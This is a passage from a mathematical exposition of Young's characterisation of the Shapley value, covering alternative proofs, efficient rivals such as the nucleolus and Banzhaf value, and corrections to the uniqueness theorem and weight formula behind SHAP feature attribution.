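The proof starts with the zero game, in which every subset is worth 0. All players contribute identically, so symmetry gives them the same number. These numbers sum to 0 by efficiency, so each is 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, all of them 0, so it also gets 0 by marginality.

Casajus and Kohl (2012) give a clear version of the rest of the proof in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*. It is an induction on the number of unanimity games with nonzero weight in v. If there are none, v is the zero game. Otherwise, assume that the axioms force the Shapley value in every game with fewer such terms than v.

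If a player i is missing from the group in at least one term, we can delete every term whose group does not contain i, and by marginality i's number stays the same. The new game has fewer terms, so by induction i's number there is its Shapley value. The Shapley value also satisfies marginality, so i has the same Shapley value in both games, and i's number in v is therefore its Shapley value in v.

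Any remaining players belong to every term's group. They contribute identically, so symmetry gives them the same number. Efficiency requires their numbers to sum to v(all players) minus the other players' numbers, which we already know. The Shapley value meets the same requirements, so the remaining players get their Shapley values too.

For example, let v = 6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃, where u₁₂ is the unanimity game for players 1 and 2 and u₁₃ is the one for players 1 and 3. All three players together are worth 9.

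- *Player 2* is missing from the second term. Deleting that term leaves 6u₁₂, in which player 3 is null and players 1 and 2 contribute identically. They share the 6, so player 2 gets 3.
- *Player 3* is missing from the first term. Deleting that term leaves 3u₁₃, in which players 1 and 3 share the 3, so player 3 gets 1.5.
- *Player 1* is in both terms. Efficiency leaves it 9 − 3 − 1.5 = 4.5.

A proof from Shapley's axioms would also give player 1 a score of 4.5, but it would do so by adding player 1's scores of 3 in the first term and 1.5 in the second, which linearity allows. Young's proof instead subtracts the other players' scores from the total, so it doesn't need to assume that scores from different games add up.

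No feature of the flat belongs to every term, so by marginality each feature's score equals its score in a smaller game that keeps only the terms containing it. The parking space appears in only one term and gets 15. The balcony's smaller game has weight 10 on the balcony and 20 on the balcony and view together. The view's score in this game depends only on the term with weight 20, and it gets half of that, which is 10. The game is worth 30 in total, so the balcony gets the remaining 20. The same steps give the view 40.

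These scores sum to 75. We never used that total, but we did use efficiency in several smaller games that describe only part of the flat's price. Applying Young's theorem to a prediction therefore requires accepting efficiency in these constructed games as well as in the prediction's own game.

### Young's original version

The 1982 paper covers only *superadditive* games, in which two groups with no members in common are worth at least as much together as separately. Many economic applications assume this, since two groups that gain nothing from cooperating could keep working separately.

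Within this class, we cannot freely delete terms in the proof. The majority game, u₁₂ + u₁₃ + u₂₃ − 2u₁₂₃, is superadditive. If we delete u₂₃, players 1 and 2 are still worth 1 together, but all three players together are now worth 0. The new game is not superadditive, so a rule defined only for superadditive games gives it no scores.

Young avoided this problem by starting from a larger, symmetric game, in which every group has the largest weight that any group of its size has in the original game. All players contribute identically in this game, so efficiency and symmetry give them equal shares. The original game equals this symmetric game minus nonnegative multiples of unanimity games. The induction now deletes these subtracted terms. Each deletion adds a superadditive game back, so the result stays superadditive.

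In our example, the largest weight of a pair is 6, which gives

6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃ = 6(u₁₂ + u₁₃ + u₂₃) − 3u₁₃ − 6u₂₃.

The symmetric game is worth 18, so each player gets 6 in it. To find player 1's score, we delete the last term, whose group does not contain player 1, which leaves a game worth 15. Player 2 is not in the other subtracted term and still gets 6, so players 1 and 3 share the remaining 9 and get 4.5 each. Similar steps give player 2 a score of 3. Player 3 is in both subtracted terms, so we use efficiency to find its score. The full game is worth 9, which leaves player 3 with 9 − 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. The scores are the same as before, but this time we found player 3's score last instead of player 1's.

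### Removing one axiom at a time

Young's theorem fails if we drop any one of its three axioms. The following table shows some rules that then become possible, and the scores players 1, 2 and 3 get under each rule in two games.

| Rule | Axiom it violates | 6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃ | Three-player AND game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 4.5, 3, 1.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Equal division | strong monotonicity | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
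| Contributions in the order 1, 2, 3 | symmetry | 0, 6, 3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Banzhaf value | efficiency | 4.5, 3, 1.5 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Largest marginal contribution | efficiency | 9, 6, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Median marginal contribution | efficiency | 4.5, 3, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without strong monotonicity, the other axioms would also allow equal division. Equal division gives player 3 a score of 3 in 6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃ but 1 in 3u₁₃, although player 3's marginal contributions are the same in both games.

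Without symmetry, a value can give each player its marginal contribution in one fixed order. In Casajus and Kohl's example, the members of each group instead divide the group's weight in fixed proportions. If player 1's share is always twice that of any other member, players 1, 2 and 3 score 6, 2 and 1 in 6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃.

Both of these asymmetric rules are linear, but some others are not. In a two-player game, each player has two marginal contributions, one to the empty set and one to the other player. Suppose player 1 gets the larger of its two and player 2 gets the smaller of its two. If the players are worth more together than the sum of their individual worths, player 1 gets the whole surplus. If they are worth less, player 2 bears the whole loss. The scores always sum to v(all players), and the rule is strongly monotonic, but it is not linear. So deriving linearity requires symmetry as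 well as efficiency.

Without efficiency, Young's other axioms allow every semivalue, because a semivalue averages marginal contributions with nonnegative weights and so cannot fall unless one of those contributions falls. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) uses game-theoretic values to measure how much each axiom in a set contributes to the set's incompatibility, and notes that both the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of this measure satisfy marginality.

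Many rules that are not semivalues also become possible. A rule can give each player its largest marginal contribution, or its median one. Neither can fall if none of the player's marginal contributions falls. Both rules give null players 0 and leave additive games unchanged, but neither is linear. In the majority game, a player's four marginal contributions are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and in the AND game they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the largest is 1 in each game. In the sum of the two games, the contributions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the largest is still 1, but linearity would require 2.

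The median equals the Shapley value in any game without interactions larger than a pair, because each player's marginal contributions then lie symmetrically around its Shapley score. The flat is one such game, and its median scores of 20, 40 and 15 sum to 75. In the AND game, however, the median gives every player 0, although the players together are worth 1.

### Weakening marginality

Equal division fails marginality because a player's share changes whenever the total changes. Basteck and Huettner question whether failing marginality should disqualify a rule. Marginality prevents a player's share from depending on what the other players produce among themselves, which may seem too strict when the total changes dramatically.

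They therefore consider *constrained marginality*, which requires a player's number to stay the same only when its marginal contributions and v(all players) both stay the same. Equal division satisfies this, and so does any mixture of equal division and the Shapley value. For example, the average of the two gives players 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 3.75, 3 and 2.25 in the game 6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃.

A directional version of the weaker axiom requires that a player's number not fall if neither v(all players) nor any of the player's marginal contributions falls. Basteck and Huettner cite a 2014 theorem by Casajus and Huettner showing that, except when there are exactly two players, the symmetric and efficient rules that satisfy this condition are precisely the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. If we also require null players to get 0, only the Shapley value remains.

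The null-player condition thus follows from Young's axioms, but we have to add it separately once we weaken marginality in this way. The condition is easy to justify for a price breakdown, but more debatable when the players are people, who might want to share some of their joint income equally.

### How efficiency produces linearity

Marginality makes each player's number a function of that player's marginal contributions alone. Efficiency links these functions by requiring their results to sum to v(all players) in every game. With two players, working out what this implies takes only a few lines of algebra.

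Let a and b be the stand-alone worths of players 1 and 2, and let c be the extra worth that they create together, so that v(all players) = a + b + c. By marginality, player 1's number depends only on a and c, so we can write it as f(a, c). By symmetry, player 2's number is f(b, c), with the same function f. Efficiency then requires

f(a, c) + f(b, c) = a + b + c

for all values of a, b and c. Setting b = a gives 2f(a, c) = 2a + c, and therefore

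f(a, c) = a + c/2.

This is the Shapley value, and it is linear although we didn't assume linearity. Without efficiency, f could be almost any function. For example, f(a, c) = a² gives the squared stand-alone worth, and f(a, c) = max(a, a + c) gives the largest marginal contribution.

Young's theorem relies more on efficiency than the semivalue theorem does. In the semivalue theorem, the other axioms already reduce a rule for n players to n nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and efficiency only determines those weights. In Young's theorem, a player's value can initially be any suitable function of its 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions (512 for ten players). Efficiency and symmetry together imply that this function is linear and gives null players 0, and they also determine its weights.

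If we drop efficiency from Shapley's axioms, linearity remains because it is a separate axiom. Young's argument for linearity depends on efficiency, so we lose both when we drop efficiency from his axioms. To derive the semivalues without efficiency, we therefore have to assume linearity directly, as Dubey and colleagues did.

The argument also depends on the kind of game. De Clippel and Serrano study games in which a group's worth can depend on how the players outside it organise themselves, just as a firm's profit may depend on whether its two competitors form a cartel. A player's marginal contribution to a group then depends on whether the player works alone or joins another group after leaving. If a player's number may depend on all these contributions, efficiency and symmetry no longer imply linearity.

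With three players, we can measure how much each player gains or loses when the other two join forces, apply any function to that amount, add the result to the player's score, and subtract half of it from each of the other two scores. These changes cancel out, so the scores still sum to the correct total, even if the function is not linear. De Clippel and Serrano restore uniqueness by counting only what a group loses when a player leaves and stays alone. Feature attribution doesn't have this problem, because v(S) depends only on which features are in S.

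### Pintér's proof

Hervé Moulin gave another proof of Young's theorem for three players in 1988. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) gives a proof for any number of players that does not use unanimity games. The proof changes the game step by step until all the players are interchangeable, and keeps one player's marginal contributions fixed at each step.

Pintér illustrates the method with a three-player game in which each player alone is worth nothing. The next table shows this game as v, along with two other games, w and z.

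| Game | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

We can find player 2's number in v by starting with z, where all three players are interchangeable and so each gets 1. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in w as in z, so it also gets 1 in w. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in w and share the remaining 3, so each gets 1.5. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in v as in w, so it gets 1.5 in v, which is its Shapley value. Similar chains give the other players' numbers.

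The method also proves the theorem for some restricted classes of games, as long as every game in the chains stays within the class. Pintér proves the theorem for several such classes, including *monotone* games, in which worth never falls when a player joins, and *strictly monotone* games, in which it always rises.

Proving uniqueness for all games does not guarantee it for a smaller class, because a rule defined only on that class has fewer requirements to meet. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms single out the Shapley value among rules for monotone games but not among rules for strictly monotone games. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the null-player condition never applies, and equal division satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. Young's theorem still excludes equal division because it fails marginality.

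The chains can leave some classes of games, such as the class of superadditive games when there are more than three players. Young's theorem still holds for superadditive games, but showing this requires Young's own proof.

### How many games must the axioms cover?

Young's axioms compare scores across games, so they put little constraint on the scores within a single game. In 6u₁₂ + 3u₁₃, for example, no two players contribute identically and no player is null, so any three scores that sum to 9 satisfy the axioms within that game.

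Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms need to hold only for games made by adding and subtracting *subgames* of the original game any number of times, not for every possible game. The subgame for a group T keeps the worths of all subsets of T and treats players outside T as if they made no difference. On this collection of games, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition, together with either additivity or strong monotonicity (which Neyman calls strong positivity), determine the Shapley value of the original game.

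Young's induction helps explain why this collection is large enough. For the flat, if we take the subgame for the balcony and the view and subtract the subgames for each alone, we get the unanimity game for that pair, with its weight of 20. We can isolate every other term in the same way, so the collection contains all the games that the induction reaches by deleting terms. It also contains the zero game, so strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry again imply the null-player condition.

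We can therefore single out the scores of 20, 40 and 15 without considering other flats or other pricing models. But the axioms must hold in games such as the one in which only the interaction between the balcony and the view has any worth, even if no actual flat is priced that way.

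## Are there other efficient values, and can efficiency be replaced?

If we keep efficiency and drop one of Shapley's other axioms, we get rules that still distribute exactly the total but divide it very differently from the Shapley value.

Suppose that a roof terrace adds 18 to the price of a flat if a lift, a staircase or both lead up to it, and that none of the three adds anything otherwise. Then v is 18 for the subsets that contain the terrace and at least one way up, and 0 for every other subset. The following table shows how six efficient rules divide the 18.

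| Rule | Axiom it gives up | Terrace | Lift | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Contributions in the order terrace, lift, stairs | symmetry | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Equal division | null player | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Solidarity value | null player | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Nucleolus | linearity | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Egalitarian least core | linearity | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Random orders

The fixed-order rule adds up because its sum telescopes. If players a, b and c join in that order, their contributions sum to

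[v(a) − v(∅)] + [v(a, b) − v(a)] + [v(a, b, c) − v(a, b)] = v(a, b, c) − v(∅).

The worths in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Averages over orders therefore add up too, whatever probabilities the orders have. Game theorists call such averages *random-order values*, and the lists of scores they produce in a given game make up its *Weber set*. In feature attribution, Il Idrissi and colleagues point to a 2020 proposal by Frye and colleagues to choose probabilities that reflect known causal relations among the features.

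Robert Weber derived the semivalues from a wider family in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). Like Dubey and colleagues, he wanted to measure what each player can expect from a game, and these amounts need not add up to the worth of the full coalition. A *probabilistic value* gives each player i its expected marginal contribution, using i's own probabilities pᵢ(S) of joining each subset S of the other players. The semivalues are the special case in which the probabilities are the same for all players and depend only on the size of S.

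Weber proved that a probabilistic value is efficient exactly when it is a random-order value. The telescoping sum shows that every random-order value is efficient. For the converse, we can again picture water flowing from the empty set to the full set, with pᵢ(S) as the flow along the step on which i joins S. Efficiency requires inflow to equal outflow at every subset in between, and one unit to arrive at the full set. We can then build a random order one player at a time, choosing the next player j from each subset T with probability pⱼ(T) divided by the total outflow from T. The chance of reaching T and then adding j is pⱼ(T), so these random orders reproduce the original value.

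The same family follows from a condition that does not involve probabilities. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, call a rule reasonable if, for every v that never falls as players join, it gives each player at least their smallest marginal contribution and at most their largest. They show that every linear, efficient and reasonable rule is a mixture of the n! fixed-order rules.

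Giving all orders the same probability produces the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues state that no other probabilities do, but this is true only for up to three players. With four players, we can keep only the 12 orders that an even number of swaps produces from 1, 2, 3, 4, and make those equally likely. For any player i and any set S of players ahead of it, at least two players are ahead of i or at least two are behind. Swapping two players on the same side of i turns a kept order into a discarded one and vice versa, so we keep exactly half of the orders in which S is the set ahead of i. Every pᵢ(S) therefore stays the same, and the rule is still the Shapley value.

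### Sharing out the unanimity terms

Instead of choosing orders, we can choose how the members of each group T share the weight of its unanimity game. If member i's share is λᵢ(T), then

score(i) = Σ λᵢ(T) × weight of T,

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain i. The shares within each group are nonnegative and sum to 1. The scores then sum to the total of all the weights, which is v(all players), so every such rule is efficient. The possible lists of scores make up the *Harsanyi set*. According to Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Vasil'ev studied this set in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen discovered it independently in 1977.

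When players arrive in a fixed order, the last member of each group to arrive receives the group's whole weight, because the group's unanimity game is worth nothing until then. So a random-order value is a sharing rule in which λᵢ(T) is the probability that i arrives last among the members of T. The Weber set therefore lies inside the Harsanyi set, as Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev (2002) note in *On Harsanyi Payoff Vectors and the Weber Set*.

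The Harsanyi set can be larger than the set of random-order values. A player who arrives last in a group also arrives last in every subgroup that includes that player, so under random orders a player's share cannot grow as the group grows. Under other sharing rules, it can. In the terrace game, the terrace and lift have weight 18, the terrace and stairs have weight 18, and all three together have weight −18 because the second way up is redundant. If the terrace takes both pair terms and the lift takes the three-way term, the terrace scores 36, the lift −18 and the stairs 0. These scores sum to 18, but the lift gets a negative score although it never lowers the price.

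The flat with the balcony has no negative weights, and Dehez notes that the two sets coincide in such games. The only weight to share is the 20 for the balcony and the view. The balcony can therefore get anything from 10 to 30, and the view gets the rest of their combined 60. The parking space always gets 15.

A single axiom separates these families. Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, starts from efficiency, the null-player condition and additivity, and collects the results of adding one more condition:

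- Requiring that scores scale with the game, which completes linearity, leaves all rules that share out the unanimity terms, including rules with negative shares.
- Requiring nonnegative scores whenever no unanimity weight is negative leaves the Harsanyi set.
- Requiring nonnegative scores whenever v never falls as players join leaves the random-order values. This is Weber's result.

If we drop symmetry from Shapley's four axioms, the other three allow values besides the random-order values, and we have to add monotonicity to rule those out. We don't need to add it when we keep symmetry, because the four axioms then allow only the Shapley value, which is monotonic.

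Dropping symmetry from Young's axioms is harder. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, concluded that with three or more players, efficiency, strong monotonicity and the null-player condition leave only the random-order values, which are all linear. But a three-player rule provides a counterexample. It splits every unanimity term equally among the members of its coalition, except the term for players 1 and 2. Player 1 gets two thirds of that term's weight if it is positive and one third if it is negative, and player 2 gets the rest. This rule satisfies all three conditions, but it is not linear, because player 1 gets 2/3 in u₁₂ and −1/3 in −u₁₂. The published proof lets the players' marginal contributions vary more independently than they can in any game. Besner's version of the theorem excludes the counterexample by adding a condition on the proportions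 in which two players share a term.

### Credit for players who add nothing

Equal division gives null players a full share. Its characterization differs from the Shapley value's by one axiom, as van den Brink (2007) showed in *Null or nullifying players*. A *nullifying* player makes every group it joins worth 0. If we keep Shapley's other axioms but require a score of 0 for nullifying players instead of null players, equal division is the only possible rule.

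The *solidarity value*, which Nowak and Radzik introduced in 1994, lies between the two in the terrace game. The Shapley value has players arrive in random order and gives each one what it adds on arrival. The solidarity value instead gives the arriving player the average, over everyone now present including itself, of how much v would fall if that one player left. For example, when the terrace arrives last, v would fall by 18 if the terrace left and by 0 if only the lift or only the stairs left, so the terrace gets 18/3 = 6. Its average over all orders is 8. If we add the front door's colour as a player, it gets 3.125 because it shares in what the others contribute.

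Many other values are efficient, linear and symmetric. In *Socially acceptable values for cooperative tu games*, Driessen and Radzik describe all of them as Shapley values of modified games, where the worth of every subset of size s is multiplied by a constant bₛ and v(all players) is unchanged. Setting every bₛ to 0 gives equal division, and bₛ = 1/(s + 1) gives the solidarity value. In the terrace game, the solidarity value's constants reduce the worth of the terrace and one way up together from 18 to 6, so the terrace gets 8 and each way up gets 5.

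With n players, the recipe leaves n − 1 constants free, and the null-player condition requires them all to be 1. For example, with two players, if player 1 is worth 1 and player 2 adds nothing, the recipe gives player 2 a score of (1 − b₁)/2, which is 0 only if b₁ = 1.

### Scores from an optimisation problem

The *nucleolus* compares what each subset could achieve alone with what its members get. Call v(S) minus the sum of the members' scores the shortfall of S. Among all efficient lists of scores, the nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. (The original definition also guarantees each player at least its stand-alone worth. Without that condition, game theorists speak of the pre-nucleolus, which exists in every game.)

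In the terrace game, any positive score for the lift would leave the terrace and the stairs with less than the 18 they are worth together. The same argument applies to the stairs, so the terrace gets all 18. The Shapley value gives replaceable features some credit, because in some orders the lift arrives after the terrace and before the stairs.

The *least core* consists of all efficient lists of scores that minimise the largest shortfall, regardless of the second largest. It may contain many lists, and the *egalitarian least core* is the one with the smallest sum of squares. The full set always has a shortfall of 0, so the largest shortfall can't be less than 0. If some efficient lists leave no subset with a positive shortfall, the egalitarian least core is therefore the one among them with the most equal scores.

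Neither rule is linear. We can show this by adding a game worth 18 only if all three features are present. Both rules give each feature 6 in that game, so if they were linear, they would give 24, 6 and 6 in the combined game. Instead, the nucleolus gives 18, 9 and 9, and the egalitarian least core gives 12, 12 and 12. The Shapley values do add, giving 12 + 6 = 18, 3 + 6 = 9 and 3 + 6 = 9, which happen to match the nucleolus here.

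Li and colleagues attribute the least core's weakness to its efficiency condition. The least core limits how far the scores of a group S can fall short of the group's worth. Because all the scores must sum to v(all players), this also limits how far the remaining players' scores can exceed their worth, but the second limit includes a correction that depends on both groups' worths. This correction can prevent the scores from approximating v closely. Li and colleagues therefore propose rules that are neither linear nor efficient.

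### Replacing efficiency with gains and losses

Einy and Haimanko (2011), in *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom*, found a condition weaker than efficiency that still leads to the Shapley value in voting games. In these games, every group either wins (worth 1) or loses (worth 0), the full group wins, and adding members to a winning group never makes it lose. The Shapley value of such a game is called the Shapley–Shubik index. Efficiency fixes the total of the voters' values at 1, which is harmless when we compare voters within one game but can distort comparisons between games.

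Einy and Haimanko's *gain-loss* axiom requires that if a player has more power in one game than in another, some other player must have less. It does not specify which player or how much less, so it does not fix the players' total power. Einy and Haimanko combine it with symmetry, the dummy-player condition and *transfer*, a form of additivity for voting games. Under transfer, adding the same winning groups to two games changes each player's power by the same amount in both.

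The Banzhaf value violates gain-loss. If a three-member committee switches from unanimity to majority rule, each member's Banzhaf score rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and nobody loses. The Shapley scores stay at 1/3.

The proof compares games in this way. Symmetry, transfer and the null-player condition reduce a rule to weights c₀, …, cₙ₋₁ on the subset sizes, as in a semivalue, except that the weights need not be nonnegative or sum to 1. In the game where a group wins if it has more than s members, every player scores cₛ. If these scores differed between two values of s, everyone would gain by moving from one game to the other, and nobody would lose. All the weights must therefore be equal, which leaves only multiples of the Shapley value. The dummy-player condition then fixes the multiple, because it requires a score of 1 for a player who wins alone and without whom no group can win.

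For general games, the gain-loss axiom has to compare only games with the same v(all players), since everyone can gain if there is more to share. Einy and Haimanko concede that this restriction makes the axiom much less attractive as a substitute for efficiency. For feature attribution, the axiom means that if two models have the same prediction gap for a flat and the balcony scores higher in one of them, another feature must score lower there.

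*The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity* (Casajus, 2014) gives a short proof for general games, using additivity and symmetry. It compares the unanimity game u_T, where T has t members, with the additive game in which each member of T is worth 1/t. Both games have a total worth of 1. In the additive game, the dummy-player condition gives each member 1/t. In u_T, the members' scores are equal by symmetry, and outsiders get 0 in both games. If the members scored more than 1/t in u_T, they would all gain and nobody would lose. If they scored less, they would all lose and nobody would gain. Neither is allowed when the total worth is unchanged, so each member gets 1/t. The same argument works for any multiple of u_T.

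The dummy-player condition and gain-loss together replace efficiency. The dummy-player condition makes the scores add up to the total in additive games, and gain-loss extends this to other games of the same worth. Anyone who accepts both, along with additivity and symmetry, must also accept efficiency.

Casajus then replaces additivity and symmetry with the axiom about differences from the theorem cited in *ESENSC*. Under this axiom, the gap between two players' scores depends only on the gaps between their contributions. The Shapley value is still the only value that satisfies this axiom, gain-loss and the dummy-player condition together. All three conditions are needed, since the Banzhaf value violates only gain-loss, equal division violates only the dummy-player condition, and the pre-nucleolus violates only the axiom about differences. The theorem fails if we consider only voting games,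 because another rule then meets all three conditions. This rule gives 1 to a player who decides every vote, and half the Shapley score to everyone in all other games. Young's theorem also holds if we replace efficiency with gain-loss and add the dummy-player condition.

Other substitutes stay closer to efficiency. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, require that when a minimal winning group stops winning, its members lose as much power in total as the other players gain. This makes total power the same in every voting game. Alvin Roth's 1977 condition on attitudes to risk requires a player to be indifferent between being one of t members in a unanimity game and having a 1/t chance of deciding everything alone. This directly sets each member's score at 1/t.

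### Merging two players

The Banzhaf value satisfies a different condition on sums, called *2-efficiency*. If players i and j merge into a single player, so that they always join together, the merged player's score must equal the sum of their two separate scores.

In the three-player AND game, merging two players leaves a two-player AND game, in which both the Banzhaf and the Shapley value give the merged player 1/2. Under the Banzhaf value, the two players had 1/4 each before merging, so their total stays at 1/2. Under the Shapley value they had 1/3 each, so their total falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

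Ehud Lehrer characterised the Banzhaf value with 2-efficiency in 1988. Besner explains in a separate paper that Lehrer needed only one other axiom, which says that in a two-player game each player gets its stand-alone worth plus half of the extra worth the two create together. In a three-player game, 2-efficiency then fixes the sum of the scores for each pair, and these three sums determine the three scores. In the AND game, each pair's scores must sum to 1/2, so each player gets 1/4. The same step leads from three players to four, and so on. The Shapley value agrees with the Banzhaf value in all two-player games but not in all larger ones, so it must violate 2-efficiency in some larger games.

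Andrzej Nowak showed in 1997 that 2-efficiency, marginality, symmetry and the dummy-player condition together also determine the Banzhaf value uniquely, so additivity is unnecessary here too. For voting games, Haimanko (2018) weakened 2-efficiency further in *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index*, showing that, alongside the semivalue axioms, it is enough for the total power of any pair to equal the power of some single player in some game.

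No symmetric rule can satisfy both efficiency and 2-efficiency, which requires a merged player's score to equal the sum of the two original players' scores. In the three-player AND game, efficiency and symmetry require each player to get 1/3. After two players merge, efficiency and symmetry require each of the two resulting players to get 1/2, but 2-efficiency requires the merged player to get 2/3. The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency but not efficiency. In this game, it gives each player 1/4 before the merger and 1/2 after it, so the pair's total stays at 1/2 while the sum of all the scores rises from 3/4 to 1.

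## Does the uniqueness result carry over to SHAP?

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justified SHAP with Young's theorem but wrongly claimed that feature attribution does not need the theorem's symmetry axiom. Restoring the axiom repairs their uniqueness result without changing any SHAP score. Even then, the theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen the game, and different games give different Shapley scores for the same prediction.

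### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple model g that stands in for the original model f around one input x. Each feature i has a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With M features,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and φ₀ is a constant. For the flat, SHAP's explanation is 300 + 20b + 40s + 15p. This gives the right price for the full flat and for the bare one, but it prices a flat with only a balcony at 320, where the model outputs 310, because g has no interaction terms. To compare g with f, we also need a rule that turns each setting of the switches into an input for f, for instance by replacing absent features with average values. Let f_x(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present.

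Six existing methods already produced explanations of this form. One was LIME, which fits g by regression to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Another was DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties for choosing among such explanations:

- *Local accuracy*: g matches f on the explained input, so φ₀ plus the scores of the features present equals f(x).
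- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the explained input scores 0.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes and none of a feature's marginal contributions falls, the feature's score does not fall.

Their Theorem 1 states that only one explanation of this form has all three properties, and that its scores are the Shapley values. They concluded that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency.

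Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to the game v(S) = f_x(S) − f_x(∅). Local accuracy is efficiency in the same game, provided that φ₀ is the baseline output f_x(∅). The 2017 definition omits this condition, so almost any scores can satisfy local accuracy. For example, the flat's leave-one-out scores of 30, 50 and 15 sum to 95 instead of 75, but they satisfy local accuracy if φ₀ = 280, since 280 + 95 = 375. Lundberg and Lee clearly meant φ₀ to be the baseline output, which is 300 here, because their algorithm enforces it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, adds the condition to local accuracy and proves both correspondences.

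Missingness has no counterpart among Young's axioms. It resembles the null-player condition, but a null player is present and makes no difference, while missingness concerns features that the input lacks, such as words that do not occur in a text. Those features are not players in the game, and missingness only gives them no credit.

Later papers changed the definition. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) requires a score of 0 for any feature that never changes f_x. This is the null-player condition. Sarpong and Commey require a score of 0 for any feature whose value equals its baseline value. Such a feature is a null player if absent features always take their baseline values.

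### Symmetry is not redundant

Lundberg and Lee argue in their supplement that consistency already implies symmetry. Van Batenburg refutes this with two features and the outputs

f_x(∅) = 0, f_x({1}) = f_x({2}) = 1, f_x({1, 2}) = 3.

His rule removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. Removing feature 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, so feature 1 scores 2. Removing feature 2 then lowers it from 1 to 0, so feature 2 scores 1. The two features are interchangeable, so under symmetry each would score 1.5.

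The rule still has all three properties. Its scores sum to 3, and it gives absent features 0 by definition. It is consistent because each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions, so a score can fall only if that contribution falls. The same reasoning applies to every random-order value, so infinitely many explanations have the three properties.

Before Van Batenburg, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) had given a similar counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, using a fixed-order rule in the three-feature AND game. In an online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher traces the error to one line of the supplement's proof, which follows only if the features' names cannot affect the explanation. This condition, which game theorists call anonymity, already implies symmetry, so the proof assumes what it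 sets out to show.

In Van Batenburg's corrected theorem, local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency together single out the Shapley value of the game whose players are the features present in the explained input. He applies symmetry and consistency only to those features, because otherwise the properties can contradict each other. Suppose the input has feature 1 but lacks feature 2, and either feature alone would raise the output from 0 to 1. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of 0. If symmetry covered absent features, feature 1 would also have to score 0, but local accuracy requires it to score 1.

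Whether an explanation should be symmetric is a separate question. Fisher argues that people who know how information usually arrives may have reason to reject symmetry. In his hypothetical example, a health worker's estimated probability of having COVID-19 rises from 10% with no information to 98% given no cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. Under SHAP, the fever gets about 7.2 points of the 88-point increase. But clinics usually check for fever before taking a swab, and if we average only over the orders in which the swab comes last, the fever gets 10 points and the scores still add up to 88.

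People without such knowledge do seem to expect symmetry. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a decision tree in which a patient's risk score rises from 20 to 80 only when the patient has both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

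Later papers still state the theorem without symmetry, including the 2018 and 2019 papers on trees. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, list symmetry among Shapley's axioms for games, then cite Lundberg and Lee's three properties for feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey also states the theorem with only local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The error doesn't affect SHAP scores, which are symmetric anyway, but it does affect what people conclude about other methods, since a method that is not based on Shapley values may still be locally accurate and consistent.

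### An error in the printed formula

The formula in Theorem 1 is also wrong as printed. It gives the difference f_x(S) − f_x(S without i) the weight

|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!,

which is the Shapley weight for a set that i is about to join. But S already contains i here. If every feature is present, the formula requires the factorial of −1 when S is the full set, so we cannot even evaluate it. According to Fisher, the authors' errata acknowledge a typo. The weight should be (|S| − 1)! (M − |S|)! / M!.

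Van Batenburg found another problem that arises when some features are absent. In his example, M = 3 and the input has features 1 and 2 but not 3. The output is 0 for the empty set, 2 for {1, 2} and 1 for every other subset. The printed formula gives features 1 and 2 a score of 1/2 each, so the total is 1 when it should be 2. Correcting the typo alone does not help, because the weights for {1} and {1, 2} become 1/3 and 1/6, and each feature still scores 1/2. We also have to replace M with the number of features present, which is 2. Both weights are then 1/2, and each feature scores 1.

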